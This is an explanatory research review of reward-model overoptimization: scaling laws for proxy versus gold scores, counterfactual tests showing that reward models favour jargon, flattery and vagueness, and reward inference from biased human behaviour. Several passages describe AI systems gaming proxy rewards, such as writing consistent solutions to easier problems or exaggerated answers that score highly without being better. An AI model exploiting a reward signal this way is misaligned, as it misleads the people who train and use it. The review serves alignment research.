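Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as answers are optimized more strongly for a reward model's score. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of them. They then selected answers with high proxy scores, or trained a language model to write such answers, and checked the gold scores. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

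When the developer picks the best of n answers, the gold score R follows:

R = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the ones the language model usually writes. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If the peak came when the proxy was used to choose among 32 answers, the answer with the highest proxy score among about 60,000 would have, on average, no higher a gold score than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

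Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Answers 4 points above average on the proxy will then be, on average, only 2 points above average on the gold score, but a higher proxy score will still mean a higher gold score on average. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in those data, but not beyond a certain length.

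Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues also found what they call weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons perform equally well under selection, which gives mild support to outcome tests. But the gold model was itself a reward model, so the experiment couldn't measure errors that people make when they judge answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Quality still fell with too much training, and correcting for length didn't prevent it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as persisting across all the main ways of using preference data.

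Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, conclude that the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and even a perfect learner couldn't knowingly pick anything better than the best of them. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M answers is on average no more than σ√(2 ln 2M) above the mean.

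In the experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied preference comparisons in place of people, and smaller models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of them. When the labels contained no noise, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains. A gain exactly proportional to √(ln M) would rise by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase in data.

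The derivation assumes that learning about one answer reveals nothing about any other. These reward models did well on new prompts, so that can't be literally true of them. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on ln M fitted almost as well. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the general finding that more comparisons of the same kind bring slow progress.

### Changing what the reward model sees

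Developers can look for such failures before training an AI system by changing the text that a reward model scores. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did this with reward models for maths, which learn from correctness labels rather than human preferences. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. The chosen solutions were correct 66.5% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks. Removing the problem statement from the reward model's input lowered this to 66.1%.

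The drop looks small partly because the reward model had added so little. The language model scored 64.4% without it, so removing the problem reduced the 2.1-point gain by 0.4 points. With a weaker language model and a different reward model, picking from eight solutions raised the score from 24.8% to 35.2%, and removing the problem lowered it to 32.2%. In both cases, the reward model kept roughly 70% to 80% of its benefit without the problem in its input.

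Replacing the problem with an unrelated one was much worse in the second case. The score fell to 24.0%, below the level without any reward model, so the reward model does use the problem when it has one. It can work without the problem because a solution usually reveals much of it, and all the candidates were attempts at the same problem. Checking whether the reasoning is consistent is then a good way to choose among them. It would be a bad way to judge a consistent solution to an easier problem, which an AI system trained on these scores might learn to write.

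Changing one attribute of an answer at a time shows more specifically where models and people disagree. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used a language model to make answers longer, more list-like, more jargon-heavy, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. For each attribute, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. Preference models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Reward models disagreed on more than 50% of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% of those testing lists, which people also tended to like.

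The training data may partly explain this. In a sample of those data, when only one of two answers used jargon, labellers preferred that answer 54.4% of the time, perhaps because jargon accompanied good content. In the altered pairs, where the content stayed much the same, more of an attribute correlated with slightly lower human preference on average (−0.12) but with higher reward model preference (0.36).

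*DynaCF* (2026) describes a related test that starts with the answer people preferred, neutralises surface features such as formatting or tone, and checks whether the reward model's preference flips. For these tests, someone has to think of the attribute first. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to propose which behaviours a reward model favours. A proposal passes if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer raises its score and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers its score. After training on such results, the language model made proposals that passed both checks 38% to 48% of the time, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. The method is useful for finding behaviours to investigate, even though most proposals failed. Passing is evidence only about the reward model, so a developer also has to ask people whether they want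 the behaviour.

### When the model of the person is wrong

A model can also mislead in new settings because it misrepresents how a person's behaviour relates to what they want. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Berkeley and their collaborators studied this mainly with simulated people, whose true rewards they could set. The simulated people demonstrated behaviour, such as a route or a driving manoeuvre, instead of comparing two options. The researchers then used a program to infer the reward behind that behaviour.

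*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines mistaken assumptions about which options a person considered. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they noticed only its flashy packaging. A program that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, fuller pack will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

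In simulated grids with patches of lava, the median loss from such errors was zero. The average loss was at most 0.23 for four of the five kinds of error. For the fifth, it was 2.06, and the largest loss was 24.7. In that kind, the person lacked the best option and had some options that weren't on the program's list of their options. Their choice could then be the worst one on the list, which would lead the program to infer the opposite of what they wanted. Gaze data would help more here than in the dependents example, because an eye tracker could show that the shopper never looked at the cheaper peanuts.

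In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) gave simulated people biases such as short-sightedness and optimism in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards. When the program treated biased people as merely noisy, its inferences about their rewards could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In many cases, it did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong amount.

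A bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer if the model accounts for it. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward they had, so their driving revealed almost nothing about it (0.004 of a possible 1.386 nats of information). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed about half of the possible information (0.696 nats).

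How accurate does the model of the person have to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first proved a worst-case result like Skalse and Abate's, in which an arbitrarily small error in the model produces a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof puts the error on exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Hong and colleagues then proved a more hopeful result:

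average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The constant c is larger when behaviour points more sharply to one reward. The result requires, roughly, that once an action starts to become less likely as a reward rises, raising the reward further doesn't make the action more likely again. Many natural biases meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation example that doesn't.

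Hong and colleagues tested the idea with 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then mixed it with near-perfect play in different proportions to create better and worse models of the players. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately it inferred the reward, which depended on where the pad was.

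These experiments are a good reason to model people's biases. But Hong and colleagues measured a model's accuracy by the actions it predicts, not by the steps it takes to predict them. The imitation program could reproduce the players' crashes without reproducing the reason they misjudged gravity.

### Would more varied choices be enough?

Defenders of the outcome test could check the kidney model by asking about patients with two or three dependents. The slow learning that Aouad and colleagues describe doesn't count against this approach, because their theory covers only comparisons chosen without knowledge of the rewards. A developer who picks pairs on which two candidate models disagree might learn much faster.

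Targeted comparisons have improved reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggeratedly long, technical or vague answer was the worse one. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often the models and people favoured the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. Performance on a general benchmark held up. He and colleagues report similar benefits from pairs built around the behaviours their program had found. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to create training answers that are worse on one attribute that should matter. None of these methods requires a record of how anyone made their decisions.

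Someone still has to find the right attributes, and these change from case to case. *BiasReducer* (2026) reports that the most useful corrections vary between datasets and between reward models. A disagreement rate of 32.5% also leaves many errors for a search to find.

An alternative is to keep collecting comparisons of the AI system's new behavior as it trains. Gao and colleagues calculated that refreshing the reward model k times should raise the final gold score by an amount proportional to ln k, if the other constants stay the same. Tien and colleagues tried a similar approach with their robots for 50 rounds. In each round, they sampled 10 new attempts from the latest robot, added comparisons that included them, and trained the reward model and the robot further. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the robot still performed poorly. New comparisons therefore don't always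 fix the problem, though Tien and colleagues describe this as a preliminary exploration, and better versions might work.

Process evidence can also mislead, because people may change their rule in the new setting. Someone who has only seen patients with one dependent or none may never have decided how much weight to give three. Faced with patient B, they might start giving 4 points for each dependent after the first. B would then score 5 + 6 + 8 = 19 and beat A's 16. A model that copied the old threshold would predict this choice incorrectly, while the linear model would predict it correctly by luck.

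Such changes in how people decide are common enough to be a concern. Payne's participants mostly switched to noncompensatory rules when they had more options, so an accurate model of how someone compares two patients may not describe well how they would choose among 50. To work in both settings, a process model would also have to predict when people switch rules.

None of these studies shows that matching the human process improves predictions for choices unlike those in the training data. Hong and colleagues show instead that more accurate predictions of people's actions help to infer their goals. Training AI judges on experts' reasons made the judges more accurate on other benchmarks, but they may not have been deciding as the experts did. Cousins and colleagues tested their two-stage model only on pairs from the datasets they had used to fit it.

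Researchers could use the dependents example to test whether people's stated rules help predict their new choices. They would first show people only patients with one dependent or none, and then ask how they would treat a patient with more. They would use each person's answer to choose between the threshold model and the linear one, which fit the old choices equally well. They would then collect choices about patients with two or three dependents. If stated rules help, the model picked for each person should predict these choices better than applying either model to everyone. Asking about the rule might itself change how people choose, so a separate group should make the same choices without being asked.
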